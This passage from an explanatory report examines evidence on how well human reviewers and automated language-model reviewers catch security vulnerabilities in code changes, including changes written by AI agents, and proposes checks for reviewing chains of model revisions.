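The most detailed record of caught and missed vulnerabilities comes from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, which requires a review of every change. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments with security-related words. After reading the matches, they kept 516 reviews in which someone had caught a vulnerability. To study missed vulnerabilities, they took 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker and used a variant of SZZ, then manual checks, to find 374 commits that had contributed to them. They looked up the reviews that had approved those commits.

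| Type of flaw | Caught | Escaped | Share that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 | 11% |
| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 100% |

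Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws visible in a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding more of it. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function by its name, such as C's `strcpy()`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space available. But to judge access control, the reviewer has to know who can reach the code and what other parts of the program have already checked. A reviewer who sees that the ownership check on the club's bookings was deleted still has to know whether another function does the same job.

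The way the researchers collected the reviews may exaggerate this contrast. Their 105 search terms include "race", "overflow" and "deadlock", which would find comments on synchronisation and calculation. They do not include "input" or "validate". If a reviewer asked "Can this be negative?" and the author added a check, the search would have missed it. Such omissions would make input validation look harder to review than it is. The problem is probably smaller for access control, since the terms include "permission" and "privilege".

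No study described here gives a reliable overall escape rate for vulnerabilities in human-written code. Dividing 374 by 890 gives 42%, but both counts may be incomplete. The rate would be 27% if the keyword search found only half of the vulnerabilities that reviewers caught, or 59% if people had instead discovered only half of the escapes. Nobody knows either proportion, and a single escaped defect could also add several commits to the count.

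Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find what predicted whether reviewers caught the flaw in a change. The number of directories in the change was the strongest predictor, and each additional directory was associated with 24% lower odds that reviewers had caught the flaw. This may reflect the overall size of the change, because the numbers of lines, files and directories were so closely correlated that the researchers kept only directories in the model.

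Familiarity seemed to help. Reviewers were more likely to catch the flaw when they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, and when they and the change's author had often reviewed each other's work. To the researchers' surprise, reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss it. Perhaps busy reviewers read faster or get harder changes, in which case experience itself would not be the cause.

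Reviews that caught a vulnerability took longer, but this is weak evidence that reading slowly helps reviewers catch them. A reviewer who finds a flaw has to explain it, wait for a correction and check the new version, which lengthens the review.

### Whether more review means fewer defects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, compared components of the open-source application toolkit Qt and the open-source imaging libraries VTK and ITK. Coverage is the share of changes to a component that were reviewed, and participation is how much reviewers did in those reviews. They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. A longer version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), also linked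 quality to the reviewers' expertise in the code.

Hurried teams may both write worse code and review it less, which would produce the same association even if review caught nothing. The figures also cover defects of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities. Still, examining a change plausibly does more good than approving it without discussion.

Evidence conflicts on whether having more reviewers helps catch vulnerabilities. Open-source developers often repeat Linus's Law, the idea that with enough eyes on the code, all bugs are shallow. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) examined this idea in Chromium. According to Braz and colleagues, its results contradict studies that associated more reviews and reviewers with better security. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant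 difference to whether they caught a vulnerability.

Code with more reviewers may have more vulnerabilities because teams assign more people to dangerous code. If a project gives its password-handling files four reviewers and its help pages one, the password files could have more vulnerabilities even if every extra reviewer catches something. Separating the reviewers' effect from the risk of the code would require an experiment that assigned reviewers at random.

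### Where the 400-line limit comes from

The advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006. Smart Bear, the vendor of the review software Cisco was using, summarized the study in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Fifty developers reviewed 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews over ten months, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the recommended maximum.

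The researchers measured defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines of code. It dropped sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines, so they called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. They also advised reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after about an hour.

The mikeconley.ca blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* gives details from the full chapter that the summary leaves out. The defect counts came from a sample of 300 reviews, because the software's records were unreliable. A "defect" was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name could count. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews. The study had no control group.

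Most importantly, reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate of about 15 an hour, whatever the size of the review. Density depends on that rate and on reading speed:

$$\frac{\text{defects found}}{\text{lines}} = \frac{\text{defects found per hour}}{\text{lines read per hour}}.$$

If reviewers find 15 defects an hour at any reading speed, they find 50 per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour and 15 per thousand at 1,000 lines an hour. At 450 lines an hour they find 33 per thousand, almost exactly the study's average of 32. The study reports that reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per thousand lines than average, and presents this as a sign of reading too fast. But with a constant hourly rate, reviewers would fall below average at about the same speed, even if they read just as well beyond it.

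The same arithmetic affects the limit on size. If a 200-line change and a 1,000-line change each contained at least 15 defects, this reviewer would find 15 in an hour of reviewing either one. The density of defects found would be 75 per 1,000 lines in the short change and 15 in the long one.

Long changes can still be a problem. By the vendor's rule of thumb, new code has at least 50 defects per thousand lines. A reviewer who spends an hour on a 1,000-line change and finds 15 defects would therefore miss at least 35. Splitting the change into five pull requests would help only if the reviewer spent more time in total or found short changes easier to understand.

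Density can also fall for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. In the telephone software that Purushothaman and Perry studied, the largest changes had fewer faults per line than one-line changes. Where that is true, reviewers who catch the same share of defects in every change will find fewer per line in the large ones. The Cisco data can't rule this out, because nobody knew how many defects each change contained.

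When authors added explanatory notes for the reviewer, their changes had very few recorded defects. Smart Bear attributes this to authors finding their own mistakes while writing the notes. Its staff read 300 such reviews and saw that reviewers still asked independent questions. The blog's author suspects that the notes made reviewers less critical. Planting a flaw after the code's author had written the notes, then checking whether reviewers found it, would show which explanation is right.

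Later accounts present the limit as firmer than the evidence supports. SmartBear uses the Cisco study to promote its software, and the online textbook *Modern Code Review* describes "rigid numerical limits" to what people can understand. The textbook also cites a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests, in which 66% to 75% of the defects reviewers detected were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That share depends on how many pull requests were that length and how many defects they contained, so it doesn't show that reviewers were more effective at that length.

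Most changes by people are well below the 400-line limit anyway, so a team that follows it may rarely have to change anything. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) collects median sizes from earlier research: 24 lines at Google, 32 in Linux, 78 in Chrome and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent. Short changes also don't guarantee that reviewers will notice a vulnerability, since the experiments by Braz and colleagues used changes of only 137 to 160 lines.

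Newer evidence does not show a clear threshold either. *Does Order Matter?*, a 2026 study of how the order of files affects review, also compared the size of pull requests with later bugs. It reports bugs in more than 60% of pull requests with two or three files, 35% of those with ten, and more than 59% of those with 20 or more. The correlation between size and bugs was statistically significant but very weak (0.017). Because the study counted files instead of lines and did not control for what the changes contained, it can't test the 400-line rule directly, but it gives a reason to doubt that making every change as small as possible would reduce the number of bugs that escape review.

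### Limits that an experiment could test

The evidence supports four predictions about human reviewers, some more strongly than others. To test them, researchers would have to plant the same flaws under different conditions and assign reviewers at random.

1. In a fixed amount of time, reviewers find a smaller share of the flaws as a change gets longer. Researchers could plant one flaw in changes of 100, 400 and 1,000 lines. Half of the reviewers would get an hour, and the other half would get the same time per line. If detection fell only in the first group, the limit would be time. If it fell in both, length would matter in itself.

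2. Reviewers miss vulnerabilities that they would report if somebody asked them to look for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, the request raised detection by 40 to 43 percentage points. But each person reviewed one change, and the effect may fade when every pull request carries the same reminder. A test would have to run for weeks, with planted flaws in only a few of the changes.

3. Reviewers who know a file catch more of its vulnerabilities than equally skilled reviewers who don't. The support comes from developers' opinions and from associations in Chromium OS. If unfamiliar reviewers did just as well with an extra hour to read the surrounding code, teams could make up for a lack of familiarity with time.

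4. Reviewers are less likely to catch a flaw when the evidence for it is outside the diff. The deleted booking check would make a good test. Half of the reviewers would see only the `cancel` function, and the others would also see the page that calls it without checking who owns the booking. Because both groups would review the same flaw, its type could not explain a difference, as it might in Chromium OS.

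Such experiments need more people than most teams can spare. Researchers would need about 140 reviewers for each condition, nearly as many as took part in the whole 2022 experiment, to have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the detection rate from 46% to 30%.

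## Whether the same limits hold when a model wrote the change

No published experiment seems to have planted the same vulnerability in human-written and model-written changes and counted how many reviewers found it in each. Indirect evidence suggests that the limits of human review also apply to model-written changes. Reviewers have less time for each change because they receive more of them, and developers who work with a model often leave security until review, if they consider it at all. Models can make review easier by supplying tests and explanations, but these may repeat the mistake in the code.

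### More changes for each reviewer

At the company He and colleagues studied, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. In total, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer may have more than tripled.

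| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same periods as the totals, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout. Similarly, reviewers in the Cisco study found defects at a steady hourly rate regardless of how much code they had to review. In both cases, people seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review.

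A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. When people did review AI-authored changes, they wrote about 9% more comments than on other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. These changes also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. So the company's reviewers did not approve AI-authored code more readily than other code, but they had too much of both kinds to review.

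### What a revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one did not rise despite the thinner review. This is decent evidence against a surge of changes that visibly break the product, because developers notice those quickly and often revert them. But it is almost no evidence about vulnerabilities. When the agent deleted the club's ownership check, nobody noticed for almost three months, and Ana then fixed the code by adding a new line instead of reverting the commit.

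Suppose that, out of 10,000 pull requests, developers revert 100 for ordinary reasons, and another 10 introduce vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average vulnerability lifetime of 1,501 days. At that rate, developers would fix about 6% of the vulnerabilities within 90 days. Even if every fix were a revert, doubling the number of vulnerabilities would raise expected reverts only from 100.6 to 101.2, a difference too small for any company to detect.

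He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored change, and found no sign that they did. By the same formula, developers would fix fewer than 1% of vulnerabilities within 14 days. Fast growth in the number of pull requests can also hide problems. A revert comes later than the change it undoes, so each month's reverts look few compared with that month's new pull requests.

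### Security as an afterthought

Human reviewers often miss vulnerabilities when they haven't been asked to look for them. Working with a model may make this worse, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks involved security, but the instructions did not mention it. At least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first request to the model (the paper also gives the figure as all 14).

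Only two developers caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the model's code for editing a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. Much the same flaw let club members cancel each other's seats. The other developer asked the model whether any security concerns remained.

Two out of 14 is 14%, close to the 12% that uninstructed reviewers found in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues. With so few people, however, the true rate could be from about 2% to 43%. These developers were also checking code they had just requested, not a colleague's pull request. The low rate is still striking because they had discussed security in an interview minutes earlier. A general reminder may do much less than an explicit request to look for security problems in a particular change.

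Bappy and colleagues conclude that security thinking moves from writing code to reviewing it. That removes one of the two chances to stop a flaw. Suppose developers who write by hand avoid 50 of 100 possible vulnerabilities, and reviewers catch 12% of the rest. Then 44 escape. If developers leave security to the reviewers and the model avoids none of the vulnerabilities, 88 escape, even though reviewers still catch 12% of what they see.

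### Changes that announce themselves as security work

Reviewers seem more careful when an agent's pull request is openly about security. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 such pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Projects merged 61.5% of those they had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The median security pull request stayed open for 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the others.

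These totals exaggerate the difference, because Codex wrote about two thirds of the non-security pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones, and projects close Codex's pull requests unusually fast. Within each agent's work, the gap in merge rates is smaller, and the median security pull request stayed open at most a few times as long as the median non-security one, compared with about 36 times in the totals.

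| Agent | Merged, security | Merged, other | Median hours open, security | Median hours open, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Projects merged agents' security changes less often than people's (61.5% against 79.2%), but for every agent except Codex, they also merged its other changes less often than people's. Siddiq and colleagues argue that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security changes, because the merge rate for agents is 15.8 percentage points lower for security changes than for other changes, while the rate for people is only 4.3 points lower. But when each agent's drop is weighted by its number of security pull requests, the average drop for agents is about 4 points,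 nearly the same as for people.

Waiting time is also a poor measure of reading time. Half of Codex's ordinary pull requests closed within about a minute, which is too short for a careful review. The developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, or nobody may have read it.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) ran the scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each of 675 security-related pull requests from the same public dataset. In 104 of them (15.4%), the change added at least one security alert. The most frequent alerts concerned slow text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to overload a program, commands built from untrusted text, and path traversal. Nearly all the text-matching alerts came from rejected Copilot pull requests, so they provide little evidence about the code that gets merged.

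The scanner's alerts had almost no relation to the reviewers' decisions. The published figures imply that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) had new alerts, as did 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). At least 57 of the 87 path traversal alerts were in code that projects merged. Path traversal is a failure to validate input, one of the types of vulnerability that human reviewers most often missed in Chromium OS. The result is therefore consistent with reviewers missing the same types when a model wrote the change. It doesn't prove that they do, because nobody confirmed that the alerts were real vulnerabilities, and reviewers may have checked some of them and found them harmless. Rabbi and colleagues also had no human-written changes for comparison.

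Both studies selected pull requests by security-related words in their titles or descriptions, so neither sample would include a commit called "Simplify booking code". Their reviewers therefore knew that the changes involved security, much like the instructed groups in the experiments.

### The same code under a different label

In several experiments, participants saw code under different labels, which separates their attitudes to models from real differences in the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled with the name of an invented AI tool and the prompt it had supposedly received.

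Reviewers in an eye-tracking study looked longer at the labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equal thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not count how many the reviewers found, so the extra time may have helped them catch more faults or may only reflect hesitation.

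*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions, some labelled as human work and some as AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If each developer made one decision and about half accepted, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to ten percentage points. Even so, the result suggests that teams should worry more about what a change contains than about whether it is labelled as human or AI work.

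In an earlier experiment with 37 students, described in the same paper, participants accepted changes slightly less often when these were labelled as a machine's work, though the machine named was an older kind of automated repair tool. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who saw such labels paid less attention to the code and more to the tests. If people review agents' changes the same way, they could be more likely to miss a deleted check that no test covers.

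Telling people that a model wrote the code can also help them check and repair it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), participants who knew the code's origin did better at both tasks but had a higher mental workload. Participants who weren't told often failed to recognise that a model had written the code.

Practitioners say they review AI-authored changes more strictly. Of the 239 whom Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61% said they required more evidence. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. They were describing intentions, and a reviewer whose queue has doubled may not have time to act on them.

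### Knowing the code and its author

In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability if they had often reviewed the same file and had worked with the author before. Familiarity with the author helps less when an agent wrote the change, because the reviewer may not know what mistakes the agent usually makes or whether the person who prompted it understands the code. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, respondents relied less on the author's record when judging AI-authored changes and more on the expertise of the person who wrote the prompt. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29% of them to pause over an AI-authored change, compared with 15% for a human-authored one.

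The person who prompted the agent is often the only one who examines the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was true of 40.1% of agents' pull requests on GitHub, while the comparable figure for people's was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the prompter counts as a reviewer or as the author. The prompter did not write the lines and can see them fresh, as a reviewer would, but someone who forgot to ask for an ownership check may also forget to look for one.

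It is unclear whether human oversight is weakening. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a public dataset received no review, and that people who took part were often giving the agent instructions rather than evaluating its work. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But they also cite research showing that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, and the share without human review rose at the company studied by He and colleagues. More people may be opening agents' changes but reading each one less closely.

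There is no direct evidence on whether reviewers who know a file catch more of an agent's mistakes in it, or whether people lose that knowledge as models write more of the code. Reviewers probably still find it hard to judge code outside the diff when a model wrote the change. Agents' security-related pull requests touched 30 files on average, twice as many as their other pull requests, so their reviewers had a lot of surrounding code to understand.

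### Explanations that are usually right

An agent can explain how its change fits with code outside the diff, but this helps only if the explanation is correct. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) checked statements that Claude made to a developer over several weeks while writing a 21,000-line tool for recovering data formats from Apple's software. Two language models compared about 3,900 statements with the code and its later history, and a person checked 400 of the verdicts.

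| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Reports a fact, such as a test result | 94.3% |
| Explains how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnoses the cause of a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposes a fix or a design change | 79.4% |

The last figure is misleadingly low because it counts as inaccurate 107 proposals that the developer did not adopt, some of which may have been good. Without those proposals, the figure is 93.4%, so there is little sign that the agent was worse at proposing fixes than at explaining code.

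Small error rates add up over a long answer. If an answer contains five independent statements, each with a 94.3% chance of being correct, there is a 25% chance that at least one is wrong. In Leith's data, 23% of answers contained an error even without counting the proposals. In one case, the agent told the developer that a missing file was in the agent's separate workspace. Soon afterwards, the agent ran the developer's command there and got the same error, because the file had never existed.

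Anyone could have checked that claim in seconds. A claim like "this change does not affect who can cancel a booking" takes much longer to check, and a reviewer who has found the last ten explanations correct may stop checking. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The same worry arose about authors' notes in the Cisco study.

Leith also counted errors that the agent's tests caught before any commit, which occurred in 15 of 105 code-generation events (14.3%). Eight were mistakes in the tests, four were mistakes in the tool's own code, and in three the agent had changed the code correctly but not updated the tests. Reviewers never see these errors, which is a benefit of having an agent run its tests, but the count does not measure how many errors the tests missed.

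This evidence comes from one project and one family of models, with no human baseline. The statements were part of a conversation with the developer, not descriptions written for a reviewer, and the study did not examine claims about security. The study supports the modest conclusion that a capable agent's explanations can be wrong often enough that a reviewer should not accept them as proof. The percentages may not apply to other projects.

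### Second and third rounds

When a reviewer asks for corrections, the agent submits a new version, and the reviewer can read the whole change again or only the latest edit. No study covered here measured which one reviewers do, and the number of review rounds doesn't show how much they reread. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds after adjusting for the author, month and size of the change.

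Either habit can miss a vulnerability. Suppose an agent's first version adds a `cancel` function with the ownership check. Ana asks for something shorter, and the second version drops the check. If she rereads the whole change, she sees a new function and no deleted lines, because the diff compares the second version with the club's existing program, which never had that function. She would have to compare the two versions to see that the check was removed.

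A reviewer who reads only the latest edit could miss the phone-number flaw described earlier, if the agent's first version added the lookup function and its second version called it from a public page. The second edit would contain only a harmless-looking call to a function that had already passed review. To catch both flaws, a reviewer would have to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original code, and agents rework code so quickly that it is easy to ask for another round.

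### The case that model edits are easier to review

An agent can help a reviewer in ways that few colleagues have the time or patience for. It can split a large change into five small ones, add a test for every objection, explain an unfamiliar function and submit a correction within minutes. Reviewers can also ask it basic questions without embarrassment and reject hours of work without upsetting anybody. If lack of time and unfamiliarity with the code limit human review, this help directly addresses both.

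Agents already supply some tests and explanations with their code. Among the security-related agent pull requests that Siddiq and colleagues read, 58% involved work on tests and 54% documentation. Rabbi and colleagues found that 70% of the agent commit messages in their sample explained both what changed and why, while research they cite suggests that only about 56% of human messages do. In the 2024 study of developers' behaviour, model-written code also typically had more comments.

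Reviewers of a model's change can also consult the prompt, whereas with a human author they often have to guess at the original request. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 reviewers used the prompt to guide their review, and some treated it as a requirement to check the code against. A reviewer who knows that Ana asked only for tidier booking code has good reason to question any change to who may cancel a seat.

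All this makes it plausible that a careful person with enough time could review some model-written changes better than equivalent human ones. But we lack evidence that reviewers catch more flaws as a result. In Rabbi and colleagues' data, pull requests that included test code had about half the odds of acceptance and took longer to close, after adjusting for size and other factors. Reviewers may have found the tests unconvincing, or agents may have added tests mainly to difficult changes. Commit messages that explained what changed and why made little difference to acceptance for three of the five agents.

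The agent also tends to write tests based on its own assumptions. Unless Ana thinks to ask for a test in which Ben tries to cancel her seat, the agent may write twenty tests in which members cancel their own seats, and all of them will pass despite the missing check. If she does ask, the agent can write the test almost at once, and it will reveal the problem immediately.

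## How to decide what people must check

The best automated reviewers now find about three quarters of the vulnerabilities in a set of real changes, so human review adds most where these tools fail. They fail more often on logic errors, flaws spread over several files, and missing checks that a reviewer can recognise only by reading unchanged code. These weaknesses suggest six things for a person to check when a model revises code repeatedly. Some of the six have good evidence and others rest on inference, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

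### What automated reviewers catch

Eight models reviewed the 265 vulnerable changes in SecPRBench, most of which Yang and colleagues had confirmed by replaying an attack. Each model had the diff, the commit message and the full repository, but no hint about the flaw. A model received credit only if one of its findings explained what caused the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 graded all the findings, including its own, and an older judge model agreed with it on 96.9% of the non-empty reports.

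| Model | Recall | Correct finding listed first | Findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 1.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 2.2 |

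The top four models did not differ significantly from one another. They found about half of the flaws that few other models found, while the remaining four found at most a fifth.

In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program might already have freed. All eight models flagged the right file, but four described a memory leak. A developer who fixed only a leak would have left the pointer in place, so someone has to confirm the mechanism before acting on a warning.

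Logic errors were harder to find than memory errors, with an average recall of 51.5% compared with 73.1%. Recall also fell from 69.6% when the cause was in one file to 38.5% when it involved five or more. All the projects use C, C++ or Rust, and people presumably wrote most of the changes, so the results may not apply to web applications or to code written by models.

Results were less encouraging in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), which tested three models on 40 pull requests that had introduced vulnerabilities at Airbnb. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. These models are older than the best ones in SecPRBench, and they were instructed to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm.

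Opus 4.7 opened no files in 12 of the 40 reviews. These failures were concentrated in small diffs, such as a one-line parameter change or a new feature flag, where the researchers say authorisation flaws most often enter unnoticed.

SecPRBench does not measure false alarms. The models still reported problems after the researchers had repaired the known flaw (the top four averaged 2.2 to 3.4 findings per change), but nobody checked how many of these were real. For a rough indication, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, tested their own reviewer, PRGuard, on 50 changes that contained a complete security fix. It wrongly blocked five when running on GPT-5.5 and four on a DeepSeek model. Ordinary changes might cause fewer false alarms, since all 50 of these involved security-sensitive code.

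### Expected escapes

A team can estimate how many vulnerabilities will get past all its checks with

$$E = N \, v \prod_j m_j.$$

$N$ is the number of changes, $v$ is the share that introduce a vulnerability, and $m_j$ is the share of vulnerabilities missed by check $j$.

Suppose agents and people make 1,000 changes, of which 2% introduce a vulnerability. An automated reviewer catches 75% of the 20 vulnerabilities and leaves five. A person then catches 30% of those, so

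$$E = 1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 \times 0.70 = 3.5.$$

This assumes that developers act on every correct finding. If they dismiss a fifth of them, the automated reviewer effectively catches only 60% of vulnerabilities, and 5.6 escape. False alarms make developers more likely to dismiss correct findings. A reviewer that wrongly blocked 10% of the 980 harmless changes would produce 98 false blocks alongside 15 correct ones.

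### Why the misses overlap

The formula also assumes that the checks miss vulnerabilities independently of one another, which can be badly wrong. In SecPRBench, all eight models missed the same 23 of 265 vulnerabilities, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives an expected 0.05.

Shared training data could explain some of this. So could grading errors or criteria that were too strict, as Yang and colleagues point out, and their data cannot separate these causes. Differences in difficulty would be enough to produce a large overlap, even between models with nothing in common. Suppose 80% of vulnerabilities are easy, and each of two reviewers finds 90% of them. The rest are hard, and each reviewer finds 15%. Both reviewers then have an overall recall of 75%, which would suggest that 6% of vulnerabilities escape both. The true share is

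$$0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.85^2 \approx 15\%.$$

For two checks, the correct formula is

$$E = N \, v \, m_1 \, m_{2 \mid 1},$$

where $m_{2 \mid 1}$ is the share that the second check misses among the vulnerabilities that have already escaped the first. In the example with 1,000 changes, a person who catches 30% of all 20 vulnerabilities catches six. If those six include the five that the automated reviewer missed, nothing escapes. If the automated reviewer had already caught all six, five escape and the person has added nothing. A team therefore needs to know what people find after the automated reviewer has finished, and no study covered here measured that.

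The best models found three quarters of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench, all of which had entered the projects' code and so had got past whatever human review took place. This is some reassurance that models can catch what people miss. But the human reviewers worked without an automated report, and people who have one may read less closely.

Adding models helps up to a point. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 of the 265 vulnerabilities, compared with 207 for Grok alone. The other five models added only four more. Anthropic's security-focused review software, running on Opus 5.5, found six of the 23 that all eight models had missed, but the reports containing those six each listed 14 to 32 findings for someone to read.

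It is less clear that the reviewers have to be different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. Song also discarded one set of same-model results because its origin was uncertain.

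Models that write code share errors too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that various agents had written in three languages from one specification. They ran the programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting works well when only one model makes a mistake, but much less well when most of the models make the same one. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were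 wrong.

### A procedure for a revision chain

People should therefore concentrate on what automated reviewers miss. Human reviewers are also poor at judging access control and code outside the diff, so telling someone to read the change again is unlikely to help much. The experiments with security instructions suggest that asking them specific questions would help more. Agents can do much of the searching, while a person decides whether the result is acceptable.

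1. Compare the code with the last version a person approved, and also with the previous edit. As the earlier examples of the dropped ownership check and the phone-number lookup showed, either comparison can miss a flaw that the other reveals. There is some evidence for looking at the combined change. Majumdar (2026), in *CrossCommitVuln-Bench*, studied 15 Python vulnerabilities, each built up by several harmless-looking commits. Scanners raised a relevant warning for two when they checked the commits one by one, and for four when they checked the complete code. The set is small, and Majumdar chose cases that were hard to see in single commits. That people do better with both comparisons is an inference. Neither comparison helps if the approved version already contained half of the flaw.

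2. Look for checks that the chain removed or moved. The evidence is good that tools can spot a removal when it is plain in the diff. In 37 test changes that took out a security protection, PRGuard identified the resulting flaw every time with either of its models. It blocked only 26 of those changes with GPT-5.5 and 33 with DeepSeek, however, so a person should read its comments even when it lets a change through. Moved checks are harder, because the same condition still appears somewhere in the code. Agyekum and Santos attributed 79% of security regressions to restructuring, but only by their loose count, which includes many doubtful cases. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) recommends that review tools show edits that change behaviour separately from restructuring. This is sensible advice, but it is an inference that it would help reviewers catch moved checks.

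3. Read unchanged code that relies on the edited part. This step has the clearest evidence of a weakness in automated review. Chen and colleagues found that CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, identified 16 of 24 flaws when the evidence was in the files the change touched, and none of seven when it was elsewhere. In one SecPRBench case, a change to Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, altered the meaning of a number that one function expected. An unchanged caller kept sending the old kind of number, so the program could access the wrong table. An agent can list every caller, but a reviewer should also look for code that does a similar job without calling the edited function, such as a second page for the same task. Whether people catch more flaws this way is untested.

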